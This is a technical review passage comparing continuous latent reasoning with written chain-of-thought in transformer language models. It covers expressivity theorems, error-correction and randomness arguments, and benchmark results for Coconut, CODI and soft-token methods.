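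For graphs with few edges, $n^2$ is no longer the best upper bound. Breadth-first search takes a Word RAM about $n + m$ steps on a graph with $m$ edges, and the simulation by Li and colleagues turns this into roughly $(n+m)\log n$ tokens. With 1,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, that is about 40,000 tokens, compared with a million for $n^2$, ignoring constant factors. The vectors in their simulation widen with the input, but much more slowly than those of Zhu and colleagues. On dense graphs, where $m$ is close to $n^2$, the simulation does not improve on the $n^2$ bound.

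Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds for written chains on several algorithmic problems in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. These bounds match the best constructions up to logarithmic factors. But the proofs assume hard attention, which puts weight only on the best-matching positions, whereas the softmax attention in real models spreads some weight over all of them.

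The graph theorem requires wide vectors. Zhu and colleagues require the embeddings to be exactly perpendicular to one another, which takes one coordinate per token, and their layout uses three blocks of that size. With QwQ-32B's vocabulary, that would be more than 450,000 numbers per vector, about 89 times what the model has. They point out that nearly perpendicular embeddings would fit in less space, and the two-layer model they trained on the task had only 768 numbers per vector. The theorem doesn't address how superposition arises in training, which is the subject of *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), or whether trained models rely on it. *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026) has a similar theorem for the same task. In that theorem, the state evolves continuously in time, and the number of steps needed to approximate its evolution matches the distance in the graph.

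### How many traces fit

If every node has its own coordinate, there is always room for one more candidate. In a real model the embeddings have to share coordinates, and Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, asked how many candidates a vector of $d$ numbers can then hold. Their method, CoT2, reasons in soft tokens. Suppose that there are $v$ possible states and that a soft token has to identify a set of $B$ of them, reliably enough that any disturbance smaller than $\delta$ leaves the set readable. Each possible set then needs a ball of radius $\delta$ to itself. If no embedding is longer than one, all these balls lie inside a ball of radius $1 + \delta$, and comparing volumes gives

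$$\binom{v}{B} \le \left(\frac{1+\delta}{\delta}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad d \ge \frac{B \log(v/B)}{\log(2/\delta)}$$

For 50 candidates out of 1,000 and a margin of 0.01, the vector needs at least 29 numbers. The argument does not show that 29 would be enough.

The margin $\delta$, as well as the width, limits how many equally weighted candidates a soft token can hold. Exchanging one state for another in an average of $B$ embeddings moves the result by at most $2/B$, so balls of radius $\delta$ around the two averages can be disjoint only if $B$ is below $1/\delta$. With a margin of 0.01, a soft token can hold fewer than 100 candidates, however wide it is.

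Gozeten and colleagues also constructed a one-layer transformer for a puzzle where parallel search helps. The puzzle is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each of several whole numbers so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. The transformer keeps every partial sum at each step, so here it stores 2 and −2, then 3, 1, −1 and −3, then all eight totals. It stores a sum $s$ as the pair $(\cos \omega s, \sin \omega s)$, a point on a circle. Adding a number rotates the point one way and subtracting it rotates the point the other way, so each step makes two rotated copies of every stored point. At the end, the transformer drops the negative sums, which have negative sines, and picks the smallest remaining sum, which has the largest remaining cosine.

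Since the number of sums doubles at every step, $n$ input numbers require vectors of $2^{n+1} + n + 2$ coordinates. A vector as wide as QwQ-32B's could handle at most 11 numbers, and 20 numbers would take about 2.1 million coordinates. Checking every combination still requires exponential growth, but in the width of the vector instead of the number of steps. Some of this width is unnecessary because the construction stores equal sums separately. Twenty numbers between 1 and 9 have partial sums between −180 and 180, and a written chain listing every value in range at each step would need about 3,800 entries in total.

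Numerical precision becomes a limit before width does. The signs are readable only if $\omega$ is smaller than $\pi/2$ divided by the largest possible sum. Once sums can exceed about 50, bfloat16 rounds the cosines for sums of 0 and 2 to the same number, so the last step cannot determine which sum is smaller.

Small trained models show the trade-off between candidates and width more directly. Gozeten and colleagues gave two-layer models four numbers between 1 and 9, which allow 16 combinations of signs, and trained them to keep track of 1, 4, 8 or all 16. With one combination, the method is an ordinary written chain. Accuracy in per cent was:

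| Combinations tracked | 16 numbers per vector | 24 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

In the narrowest model, tracking every combination was no better than tracking one. At a width of 24 numbers, tracking all of them worked best, although the explicit construction would have needed 38. The comparison with written chains does not fully isolate the effect of continuous steps, because models trained on more combinations also saw more of the search during training.

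The rest of CoT2's theory compares one continuous chain with many written ones. It assumes that the next prediction depends only on the question and the latest token, and that a mixture of tokens leads to the same mixture of predictions:

$$p\Big(\cdot \,\Big|\, \sum_j \alpha_j e_j\Big) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, p(\cdot \mid e_j)$$

Under this assumption, a chain of soft tokens computes in one run the exact distribution of answers that sampling many written chains would only estimate. Gozeten and colleagues also studied a compromise that samples $K$ tokens at every step and averages their embeddings. They proved that the expected squared error of one such run is at most $2 - 1/K$ times that of $K$ written chains.

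This saving is real but limited. If 1% of written chains would reach the right answer, the continuous chain gives that answer a probability of 1%. The assumption also rules out a mixture having any content beyond the tokens mixed into it, so the result cannot support the flexibility conjecture, whether or not it supports superposition. The assumption suits the sign puzzle, where only the current sum matters, better than it suits reasoning in which later steps use several earlier ones.

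### Depth against size

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, cover a much wider range of problems. They use "latent thought" to mean both Coconut and looped models. They treat a calculation as a network of operations, some of which need the results of others. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence that has to run in order. Combining 1,024 items in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one remains, takes 1,023 operations but has a depth of only 10, because the operations within each round don't depend on one another.

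A written chain can do such a calculation one operation at a time, looking up earlier results in the text, so its length is proportional to the size. A latent model can do a whole round in one step if its hidden state is wide enough to hold all the results, so its number of steps is proportional to the depth. In the example, the written chain takes about 1,000 steps and the latent model about 10.

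This comparison alone does not rule out a cleverer way of writing the steps. Xu and Sato rule it out with a second argument, which applies when the number of steps grows like a power of $\log n$. Let $\mathsf{TC}^k$ be the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with the same gates as $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and depth proportional to $\log^k n$. With $\log^k n$ steps, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, while written chains can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$.

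Written chains are limited because each token holds so little information. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that $\log n$ written steps never leave $\mathsf{TC}^0$. There are only polynomially many possible chains of $\log n$ tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For example, two symbols and 10 steps give 1,024 chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have produced. This method doesn't work for ten continuous steps that each pass on thousands of numbers, because they have far too many possible histories. Xu and Sato extend the result to longer written chains by cutting them into blocks of $\log n$ steps, replacing each block with a shallow circuit, and stacking the circuits.

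Of these theorems, this one comes closest to addressing the discretisation bottleneck itself. It assumes that $\mathsf{TC}^k$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, meaning that deeper circuits can do things that shallower circuits of polynomial size cannot. This is unproved, but few complexity theorists expect it to be false.

The theorem's other conditions are more restrictive. The width of the hidden state has to grow with the size of the circuit, so a circuit with a million gates needs a vector of about a million numbers. The theorem also allows a different model for every input length, and it measures computation by the number of steps, regardless of how much arithmetic each step takes. Xu and Sato defend this measure by arguing that token-by-token decoding leaves much of the hardware idle while it waits for memory, so a looped model can do more arithmetic per step in a similar time.

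Xu and Sato's experiments agree with the theory. On graph connectivity with 32 nodes, a looped model reached 95.8% accuracy with four loops, while written chains reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4% and 64 written steps gave 82.5%. But the only continuous method they tested was looping, because they found Coconut harder to train. A looped model updates a vector at every input position on every pass, so it has far more room for intermediate results than Coconut, which adds a single vector per step.

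### Counting with coin flips

Xu and Sato also proved a result that favours written chains. Tokens in a written chain are usually sampled, and a model can use this randomness to run randomised algorithms. In Xu and Sato's setting, continuous thoughts are deterministic until the model starts producing its answer.

Some counting problems show why this could matter. Suppose we want to count the settings of three switches that satisfy "switches 1 and 2 are on, or switches 2 and 3 are on". Each alternative has two solutions, but the setting with all three switches on belongs to both, so the count is 3, not 4. With hundreds of switches and hundreds of alternatives, nobody knows an efficient way to correct exactly for all the overlaps. A randomised method repeatedly picks an alternative with probability proportional to its number of solutions, picks one of those solutions at random, and counts it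 only if no alternative earlier in the list also covers it. It then estimates the answer by multiplying the fraction of picks counted by the total with duplicates. In the three-switch example, it counts three of the four equally likely picks, which gives ¾ × 4 = 3.

Such a method can get within any chosen percentage of the true count, with any chosen probability short of certainty, in polynomial time. Xu and Sato assume that no deterministic method can do as well on some problems of this kind, specifically ones that break down into smaller versions of themselves, as the switches do once the first is set. Under this assumption, a written chain can approximate some counts in polynomially many steps, and latent thought cannot. The same holds for sampling evenly from a problem's solutions, because the correct probability for each next symbol is a ratio of two counts. In their experiments on graph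 colourings, written chains sampled the valid solutions more evenly, while the looped model concentrated on a few.

This assumption is much less certain than the one about circuits. Many complexity theorists expect that randomness never saves more than a polynomial factor in time, and a standard form of that conjecture implies that every randomised scheme of this kind can be made deterministic. No deterministic scheme is known for the switch problem, which is evidence that none exists, but not proof. Even if the conjecture is right, randomness could still make the calculation much faster or simpler. The theorem is also more about determinism than about vectors, so it doesn't cover the version of CoT2 that averages $K$ sampled tokens, which is continuous but random.

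### What remains without superposition

In the theorems of Zhu and Gozeten, one vector holds several candidates. Xu and Sato's hidden states also hold many values, but these are all actual results of the calculation rather than alternatives. Each value is a 0 or 1, which a token could express. The benefit comes from passing on many values at once, so it supports the part of the flexibility conjecture about what is lost by choosing a token, but not the part about results that there are no words for.

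An earlier theorem in *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that a two-layer transformer can represent more classes of functions if it computes its continuous tokens one after another instead of all in parallel. The theorem does not rely on superposition. The gain comes from a longer chain of dependent steps, which written tokens also provide.

Another part of the work by Li and colleagues comes closest to a theorem about an intermediate result that isn't written as a token. They wanted a transformer that runs Word RAM programs without needing wider vectors as the input grows. Such a model can't give every binary digit its own coordinate, so they encode a number $v$ in four coordinates, as $(v, 1, -v, -1)$ scaled to length one. Two codes are equal exactly when the numbers are, which lets attention find an address in memory. The difficulty is turning the code back into digits. To write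 6 in binary, lowest digit first, the model writes 0 and is left with 3, writes 1 and is left with 1, then writes 1. Each step needs the remaining number as an input, but the previous step produces that number only in its upper layers. Li and colleagues solve this by letting each step pass a short vector to the next along with its token.

The vector holds one exact value rather than a mix of alternatives, and its form is neither a word nor a blend of words. With it, a fixed-width transformer can run any Word RAM program with only a small overhead per instruction, which is a power of $\log n$ for ordinary arithmetic. This proves that wordless content can be useful, but not that a model needs it. Li and colleagues got the same number of steps with written tokens by adding one recurrent layer at the bottom of the transformer, and they leave open whether a fixed-width transformer without that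 layer could do the same.

There is also a limit to what such a separation could show, because a fixed number of coordinates with about $\log n$ bits each holds only about $\log n$ bits in total, which about $\log n$ tokens could write out. If a plain transformer could convert between the two forms, written chains would be longer by at most a logarithmic factor. The open question is therefore whether it can, and the thousandfold gap in capacity has little bearing on that.

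The four-coordinate code also shows that "$\log n$ bits of precision" can be more than common number formats provide. For numbers up to $T$, Li and colleagues guarantee a gap between matching and non-matching codes of only $1/\big(4(T^2+1)^2\big)$. If the model stores the comparison in bfloat16, it can't tell the codes for 4 and 5 apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers become indistinguishable a little above 64, and telling them apart up to a million would take about 80 bits. The number of bits still grows in proportion to the logarithm, as the theorem requires. A model could spread a number over more coordinates and need less precision in each, but that would be a different construction with a different proof.

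Each of these results proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The proofs often scale attention scores up towards infinity so that softmax picks a single position. Coconut failed when trained without its curriculum, even though its architecture could represent exactly the same functions either way. Similarly, a proof that written chains can run any polynomial-time program does not mean that a trained model will run the right one. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate the formal results to how trained models behave.

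## What choosing a token gains: error correction and randomness

A vector that encodes an exact number is useful only if the model can still read that number several steps later, and small errors can prevent this. Tokens offer some protection because two slightly different hidden states usually lead to the same token, so the next step starts from the same embedding. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that picking a token resets the error at every written step, while continuous thoughts carry it forward.

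### The reset argument

Zou and colleagues call a disturbance "sub-decisional" if it changes the token scores but not which token scores highest. When "north" has a probability of 55% and "east" 45%, their scores differ by 0.2. Raising the score of "east" by 0.1 leaves "north" on top, so greedy decoding still picks "north" and the disturbance does not reach the next step. Raising it by 0.3 makes greedy decoding pick "east". If every disturbance is sub-decisional, each step starts from the same text and picks the same token as it would have without disturbances, so the whole chain is unchanged.

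Rounding works the same way. Suppose a chain has to carry a whole number through 50 steps, and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rounding only at the end gives the right number just 52% of the time, because the noise has built up to a standard deviation of about 0.7. Rounding after every step gives the right number 99.997% of the time, because the noise from one step almost never reaches 0.5.

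For continuous thoughts, let $L$ again be the limit on how much one step can stretch differences, and let each step add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the state's $d$ numbers. If $E_M$ is the error after $M$ steps, the formula that Zou and colleagues give is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_M\|^2 = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

If the noise per step, $d\sigma^2$, is one, then with $L = 1.1$ the expected squared error is about 10 after 6 steps and about 65,600 after 50. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds about 5.3. After 50 steps, the root-mean-square error is about 256 times that of a single step at $L = 1.1$, compared with 2.3 times at $L = 0.9$.

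### Where the argument is weak

The guarantee for tokens holds by definition, because it covers only disturbances that don't change which token is picked. In the rounding example, raising the noise to a standard deviation of 0.3 removes the benefit. The final number is then right about 19% of the time with or without rounding, because rounding turns many small errors into fewer errors of a whole unit. *FoE* (2026), which analyses errors in long written solutions, describes how a wrong value, once written, stays in the text and leads to further errors. Correcting one of the later errors usually doesn't help while the original is still there.

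Picking a token also removes less error than the theorem suggests. In the theorem, the disturbance is added to the scores, after the last layer. An error that arises earlier, say at layer 20, also enters the cache, where later positions can read it whatever token the model picks.

The theorem states the formula for continuous thoughts as an equality, but the proof gives only an upper limit, because $L$ describes the direction in which a step stretches differences most. If a step stretches one of 768 directions by 1.1 and halves all the others, the formula gives 65,600 after 50 steps. The true figure is about 87, because most of the noise lies in directions that shrink.

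Shrinking every direction would keep the error bounded, but it would also erase the difference between "north" and "east". A model can do better by pulling states towards several separate values, which removes small errors and keeps the values apart. The graph-search construction of Zhu and colleagues does this when its MLP sets every coordinate to zero or one. Such a threshold has a very steep slope, so $L$ is large and the formula predicts that errors will grow rapidly, even though the threshold removes small ones. Zou and colleagues also assume that the thoughts converge or at least stay within a bounded region, where the error can't grow without limit, and they show plots in which successive thoughts move closer together.

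They also treat each thought as a function of the previous one alone. Coconut can read the question and all its earlier thoughts from the cache, so it may be able to recompute a value that has drifted. Recomputing could make the error smaller than the formula predicts, but the cache also keeps an early mistake available to every later step.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured how much errors accumulate in a model that reasons about images in vectors. The model received the correct vectors for the first few steps and then used its own. At the seventh step, the cosine similarity between the model's vector and the correct one was 0.43 when the model had produced all the earlier vectors itself, and 0.48 when they had all been correct. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Errors did accumulate, but most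 of the shortfall from 1 remained even when every earlier vector was correct.

Zou and colleagues tested their theory by adding noise to trained GPT-2 models. The accuracy of written reasoning stayed flat up to a certain level of noise and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy fell from the start. But in the model that reasoned in writing, they added the noise just before it picked a token, where it could affect only that choice, whereas in Coconut they added it directly to the thoughts that the next step takes as input. This difference explains at least part of the difference in results.

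Results from other noise tests are mixed. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, You, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 per coordinate for GPT-2 models such as Coconut, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for models based on Llama-3.2-1B. They tuned the noise to maximise the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. That share can rise even when the average attempt gets worse.

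Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called VITAL to decide at each step whether to write a token or feed back its hidden state. Under noise, their Llama-3.2-1B version lost less accuracy than Coconut, which is consistent with the reset argument. On Qwen3-1.7B, writing the most informative fifth of the tokens in each step gave an average accuracy of 65.4% on four arithmetic tests, compared with 62.1% for writing the least informative fifth and 62.0% for Coconut. Whichever fifth is written, the next step starts from a clean embedding, so the advantage probably comes from the information in the tokens rather than from the reset. Numbers make up a larger share of VITAL's written tokens than of an ordinary chain of thought.

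### Rounding without words

Error correction requires a finite set of values, but the values don't have to be words, and the model doesn't have to reduce its whole state to one of them. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, built a looped model that rounds its state after every loop. It must compute up to 128 variables, many defined from others by addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 23. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets every variable right.

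After each loop, the model reduces the state at every position to four choices from fixed lists: the kind of symbol, the variable, the operation and the value. It then looks up an embedding for each choice and adds the four together to start the next loop. During training, the model also receives the values it should have reached by each loop.

Altabaa and colleagues trained all their models on problems with at most 32 variables. Models that wrote out a chain of thought solved nearly all problems of that size and held up to about 40 variables, after which accuracy fell rapidly. A looped model with the same supervision but no rounding did better, though its accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew. Adding rounding improved accuracy further. In the most successful version, they also corrupted some of the values at random during training so that the model learned to repair mistakes. It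 solved nearly every problem with up to 128 variables. This training addresses the errors that the reset argument leaves out, those large enough to change which value is picked. They did not train an unrounded model to repair mistakes, so rounding may not be necessary for that part of the gain.

A rounded state can still hold much more information than a token. With 128 variables that each take one of 23 values, it holds about 580 bits, compared with at most 17 for a token from QwQ-32B's vocabulary. But the task was ideal for rounding, because every intermediate result is a whole number from 0 to 22 and Altabaa and colleagues could write the lists by hand. Nobody has such a list for the intermediate results of ordinary reasoning.

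A model might be able to learn a codebook, a fixed set of vectors to choose from. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) converts written reasoning into images, turns the images into vectors, and replaces each vector with an entry from a learned codebook. But a model may not use the codes it produces. *CALR* (2026) tested a discrete system that also learns from images of reasoning, and found that accuracy barely changed when the codes were random (from 0.53 to 0.52) or missing (0.51). The model was answering from the question alone, so correcting errors in the codes could hardly have helped.

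### The Symbolic Index

Zou and colleagues attribute Coconut's strength in search and its weakness in arithmetic to how committed the model is to a single option, which they measure with the Symbolic Index, the probability of the most likely token:

$$\mathcal I_S = \max_u\, p(u \mid h, x)$$

In their theory, a high index makes execution exact because small errors can't change the choice, and a low index makes exploration easier because several options stay open. They prove that the gap between the top two scores is at least $\log\big(\mathcal I_S / (1 - \mathcal I_S)\big)$, so an index of 0.99 guarantees a gap of about 4.6 and an index of 0.6 guarantees about 0.4.

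The bound guarantees a large gap when the index is high, but the gap can also be large when the index is low. If one token has a probability of 40% and 600 others have 0.1% each, the index is low but the gap is 6, larger than the minimum guaranteed at an index of 0.99. When the index is 0.5 or lower, the bound is zero or negative, so it gives no information about the gap. Yet Zou and colleagues report an index between 0.2 and 0.5 for Coconut on arithmetic and conclude from the theorem that its margin there is minimal.

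To measure exploration, they compare the model's probabilities $p$ with an even spread $q$ over the $B$ valid next steps, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, which is zero when the two match. They state that the divergence is at least

$$\log B + \mathcal I_S \log \mathcal I_S + (1-\mathcal I_S)\log\frac{1-\mathcal I_S}{B-1}$$

The formula is wrong as printed. With ten options, one at 55% and nine at 5% each, it gives a minimum divergence of 0.63, but the actual divergence is 0.45. The proof in the appendix gives a different, correct bound, which also rises as the index moves from $1/B$ towards one.

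Under the corrected theorem, probabilities can't be both concentrated and evenly spread. That is true of any model, and it doesn't show that a model has to give up one ability to gain the other. An even spread is also a poor standard for search, since a good searcher tries promising steps first. And a model can explore by backtracking in a written chain, even if every word is certain.

Zou and colleagues also claim to prove that Coconut keeps exploring, because the probability of its top option always stays below some limit less than one. But a model that gave two options 50% each and a third option zero would satisfy this condition, and the divergence would be infinite.

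The data are limited. The plots of the index come from one arithmetic problem and one logic puzzle. All the experiments used GPT-2 and a single random seed, with 330 arithmetic problems and 300 puzzles. Coconut's index was low on both examples, so the index alone cannot explain why the model does well on one task and badly on the other. Zou and colleagues argue that search tolerates errors better, and noise did reduce accuracy less on the puzzles. But each puzzle has two possible answers, so even a badly disturbed model can guess right half the time, which is not possible in arithmetic. A causal claim would require changing the index while keeping everything else fixed, and none of the experiments did this.

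It is also unclear what the index measures in a continuous thought, because the model never picks a token from a thought and Coconut's training doesn't require the thoughts to predict words. A thought that held the number 300 exactly, but in a form that the scoring table cannot read, would have a low index and look undecided. If the flexibility conjecture is right, some thoughts hold results that no word expresses, and these would also look undecided, however precise they were.

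### Varied attempts

Models that write their reasoning can also explore by running several chains, but Zou and colleagues analyze only one chain at a time. Sampling gives up the reset guarantee, because even a tiny change in the scores slightly changes each token's chance of being drawn, but it makes repeated attempts useful. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. If 40% of the attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 20%, a large enough vote will nearly always be right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often compares several attempts at one question. If the attempts are identical, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Xu and Sato showed that random choice also makes approximate counting possible.

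Plain continuous thoughts are the same on every run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TARPO*, measured the cost with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. They compared written reasoning with soft tokens in Qwen2.5 models that had no additional training. The figures are percentages:

| Test and model size | Written, pass@1 | Written, pass@32 | Soft tokens, pass@1 | Soft tokens, pass@32 |
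|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic, 1.5B | 60.9 | 95.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 |
| Grade-school arithmetic, 3B | 73.5 | 97.0 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Grade-school arithmetic, 7B | 88.0 | 97.7 | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| Competition mathematics, 1.5B | 31.7 | 78.9 | 25.3 | 37.2 |
| Competition mathematics, 3B | 55.6 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 59.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 7B | 61.2 | 87.3 | 56.8 | 68.7 |

On a single attempt, the 3B model does about equally well with written reasoning and soft tokens. With 32 attempts, the model gains 23 points on arithmetic and 29 on competition mathematics using written reasoning, compared with 5 and 4 using soft tokens. The small gains for soft tokens probably come from the final answer, which the model still samples as ordinary text.

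Pass@32 can exaggerate the value of variety, because it counts a question as solved if any of 32 attempts is right, even if no one could tell which one. On a set of four-option science questions, the 3B model with written reasoning scored 27% with one attempt, barely above chance, and 93% with 32. Random guessing would get almost every question right at least once in 32 tries.

Determinism can also lower accuracy on a single attempt. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested soft tokens on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. With a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, soft tokens averaged 72.1%, close to greedy decoding at 71.6% and well below ordinary sampling at 78.5%. With QwQ-32B, greedy decoding did as well as sampling, at 82.6% and 82.4%, but soft tokens reached only 80.1%, so a lack of randomness can't fully explain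 their lower scores.

### Putting randomness back

Wu and colleagues found that soft tokens improved on ordinary sampling once they added noise to the weights. In their most successful method, called Gumbel-Softmax, each token $i$ with probability $p_i$ gets a random number $g_i$, and its weight in the mixture becomes

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

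If "north" has a probability of 55% and "east" 45%, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the soft token is 80% "east" and 20% "north". With $\tau = 0.1$, it is 99.9% "east". As $\tau$ approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary sampling, so $\tau$ controls how close the model comes to choosing a token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the same noise to produce varied attempts for reinforcement learning.

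Hidden-state feedback has no probabilities to sample from, so You and colleagues varied the thoughts either by adding random noise to each one or by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Both methods increased the share of problems that the models solved at least once, and dropout usually increased it more. The gains varied widely between models. With dropout and 16 attempts, one model based on Llama-3.2-1B went from 44.5% to 64.9% on grade-school arithmetic, while Render-of-Thought, a 4-billion-parameter system that learns its thoughts from images of written reasoning, went only from 37.5% to 39.7%. Render-of-Thought may have gained little because its thoughts contain little about the problem, in which case varying them would be unlikely to produce a new way of solving it. In the tests by *CALR*, replacing its thoughts with those from a different problem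 hardly changed its accuracy.

Adding more noise can make results worse. In *GTS*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran 32 attempts per problem and measured how much the best attempt raised the log-odds of the correct answer compared with a run without noise. The average gain was 9.9 for a GPT-2 model that sampled written steps and 1.1 for Coconut with mild dropout. With strong dropout, even Coconut's best attempt was worse on average than its run without noise. The gap between 9.9 and 1.1 probably overstates the advantage of written steps, because a written chain that reaches a wrong number can make the model nearly certain of a wrong answer, so correcting it produces a very large gain. The share of problems with a gain of more than 0.5 was almost the same, at 62% and 61% respectively.

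Wang, Bai and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the noise for each thought, without changing the reasoning model. With enough attempts, this method solved more problems than dropout or fixed noise, though with only two attempts it could do slightly worse than no noise. Continuous thoughts can therefore be random too, but the model needs an extra component to learn which variations are useful. A language model that writes its steps already has a distribution to sample from, because it was trained to predict the next token.

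## Accuracy tests that separate wordless from continuous reasoning

Choosing a token discards information, but it also removes small errors and supplies randomness, and theory can't say which effect matters more in a trained model. The obvious experiment is to train the same model to reason both ways and compare scores. Hao and colleagues did this with GPT-2 when they introduced Coconut. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they wrote themselves about made-up categories ("Every yumpus is a rempus"). The statements in a puzzle form a graph, and the model has to work out which of two categories the subject belongs to. Accuracy in per cent was:

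| Between question and answer | Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Full written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | Questions and answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens | Questions and answers only | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Nothing | Coconut's curriculum | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Pause tokens | Coconut's curriculum | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Continuous thoughts | Coconut's curriculum | 34.1 | 97.0 |

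On GSM8K, Coconut's continuous thoughts doubled the score of a model that answers immediately, but written reasoning scored higher. On ProsQA, continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to Coconut's parallel search, but other results in the same table suggest a more ordinary explanation.

### What pause tokens control for

Hao and colleagues trained a comparison model with Coconut's full curriculum but replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens, which carry no content. Both models have the same number of extra positions, and training removes the same written steps from both in the same order. They differ only in the input to the first layer at those positions.

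Coconut's gain over the model that answers immediately therefore has three parts. On GSM8K, the curriculum adds 5.1 points even when nothing replaces the missing steps, pause tokens add 2.5 more, and continuous thoughts add another 10. On ProsQA, the same changes add 18.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points. A model trained on the curriculum solves 95.5% of the ProsQA puzzles with no intermediate steps, so Coconut's lead over written reasoning there comes almost entirely from the difference in training schedules.

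In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues repeated the comparison with the smallest GPT-2 and got similar numbers. Pause tokens scored 95.4% on ProsQA and 26.4% on arithmetic, and Coconut scored 98.0% and 35.7%. They also trained CODI, which uses continuous thoughts but no curriculum. It scored 80.0% on ProsQA, about the same as written reasoning at 79.0%. So the curriculum helps on these puzzles even without continuous thoughts, which add little on their own. Both this paper and *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) report that Coconut can solve ProsQA without its continuous thoughts.

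The ten-point difference on GSM8K is real, and a second group has reproduced it. But continuous thoughts also lengthen the chain of dependent steps, which pause tokens do not. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so with six pause tokens, information from the question can pass through 12 layers before the first word of the answer. With six continuous thoughts, the model makes seven passes in a row, and the same information can pass through 84 layers. Arithmetic problems have steps that depend on earlier steps, so a model with seven passes should do better on them than a model with one, even if each thought holds only a number that a token could have held. Hao and colleagues credit the chaining of thoughts, which they compare to the depth that written steps add. Written reasoning uses 25 tokens per problem, so its chain is even longer.

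If serial computation explains the gap, more of it might help further. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one and then two. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested Coconut with 6 to 21 thoughts in total, but accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%. This is evidence against the claim that every extra pass helps. Serial computation could still explain the gap, because most GSM8K problems take only a few steps, which leaves nothing for a longer chain to compute. The result doesn't favour richer content as the explanation either, because 21 vectors can hold 3.5 times as much as six, yet accuracy barely changed.

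### What CODI changed

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the continuous thoughts and replaced the curriculum. They suspected that a model trained in stages forgets earlier stages, so that one badly learned thought spoils those after it. In CODI, a single model learns two tasks side by side. As teacher, it writes out the reasoning and then the answer. As student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A third loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model is about to answer:

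$$\mathcal L = \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{student}} + \frac{\gamma}{M} \sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \big|\, h^{(\ell)}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{student}} \big|$$

The sum runs over all $M$ layers, and its gradient changes only the student's states. The rationale is that a written solution affects the answer by shifting the hidden states at the colon, so a student that learns the same shift doesn't need the solution. Shen and colleagues leave the last calculation out of the teacher's written solution. When they included it, the teacher could copy the result, and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%.

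With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% for answering without reasoning. It was the first continuous method to match written reasoning on this test, and it took about a third as long per problem. With Llama-3.2-1B the gap was larger, with CODI scoring 55.6% and written reasoning 61.6%.

Without the alignment loss, the GPT-2 version scored 24.5%. It still had six continuous thoughts and the same seven passes, so a long serial chain is not enough. The model also has to learn to use it. Removing the loss lowered accuracy by 19 points, nearly twice the difference between continuous thoughts and pause tokens. Shen and colleagues did not try the alignment loss with pause tokens, so their tests don't show how much of the 43.7% depends on feeding anything back.

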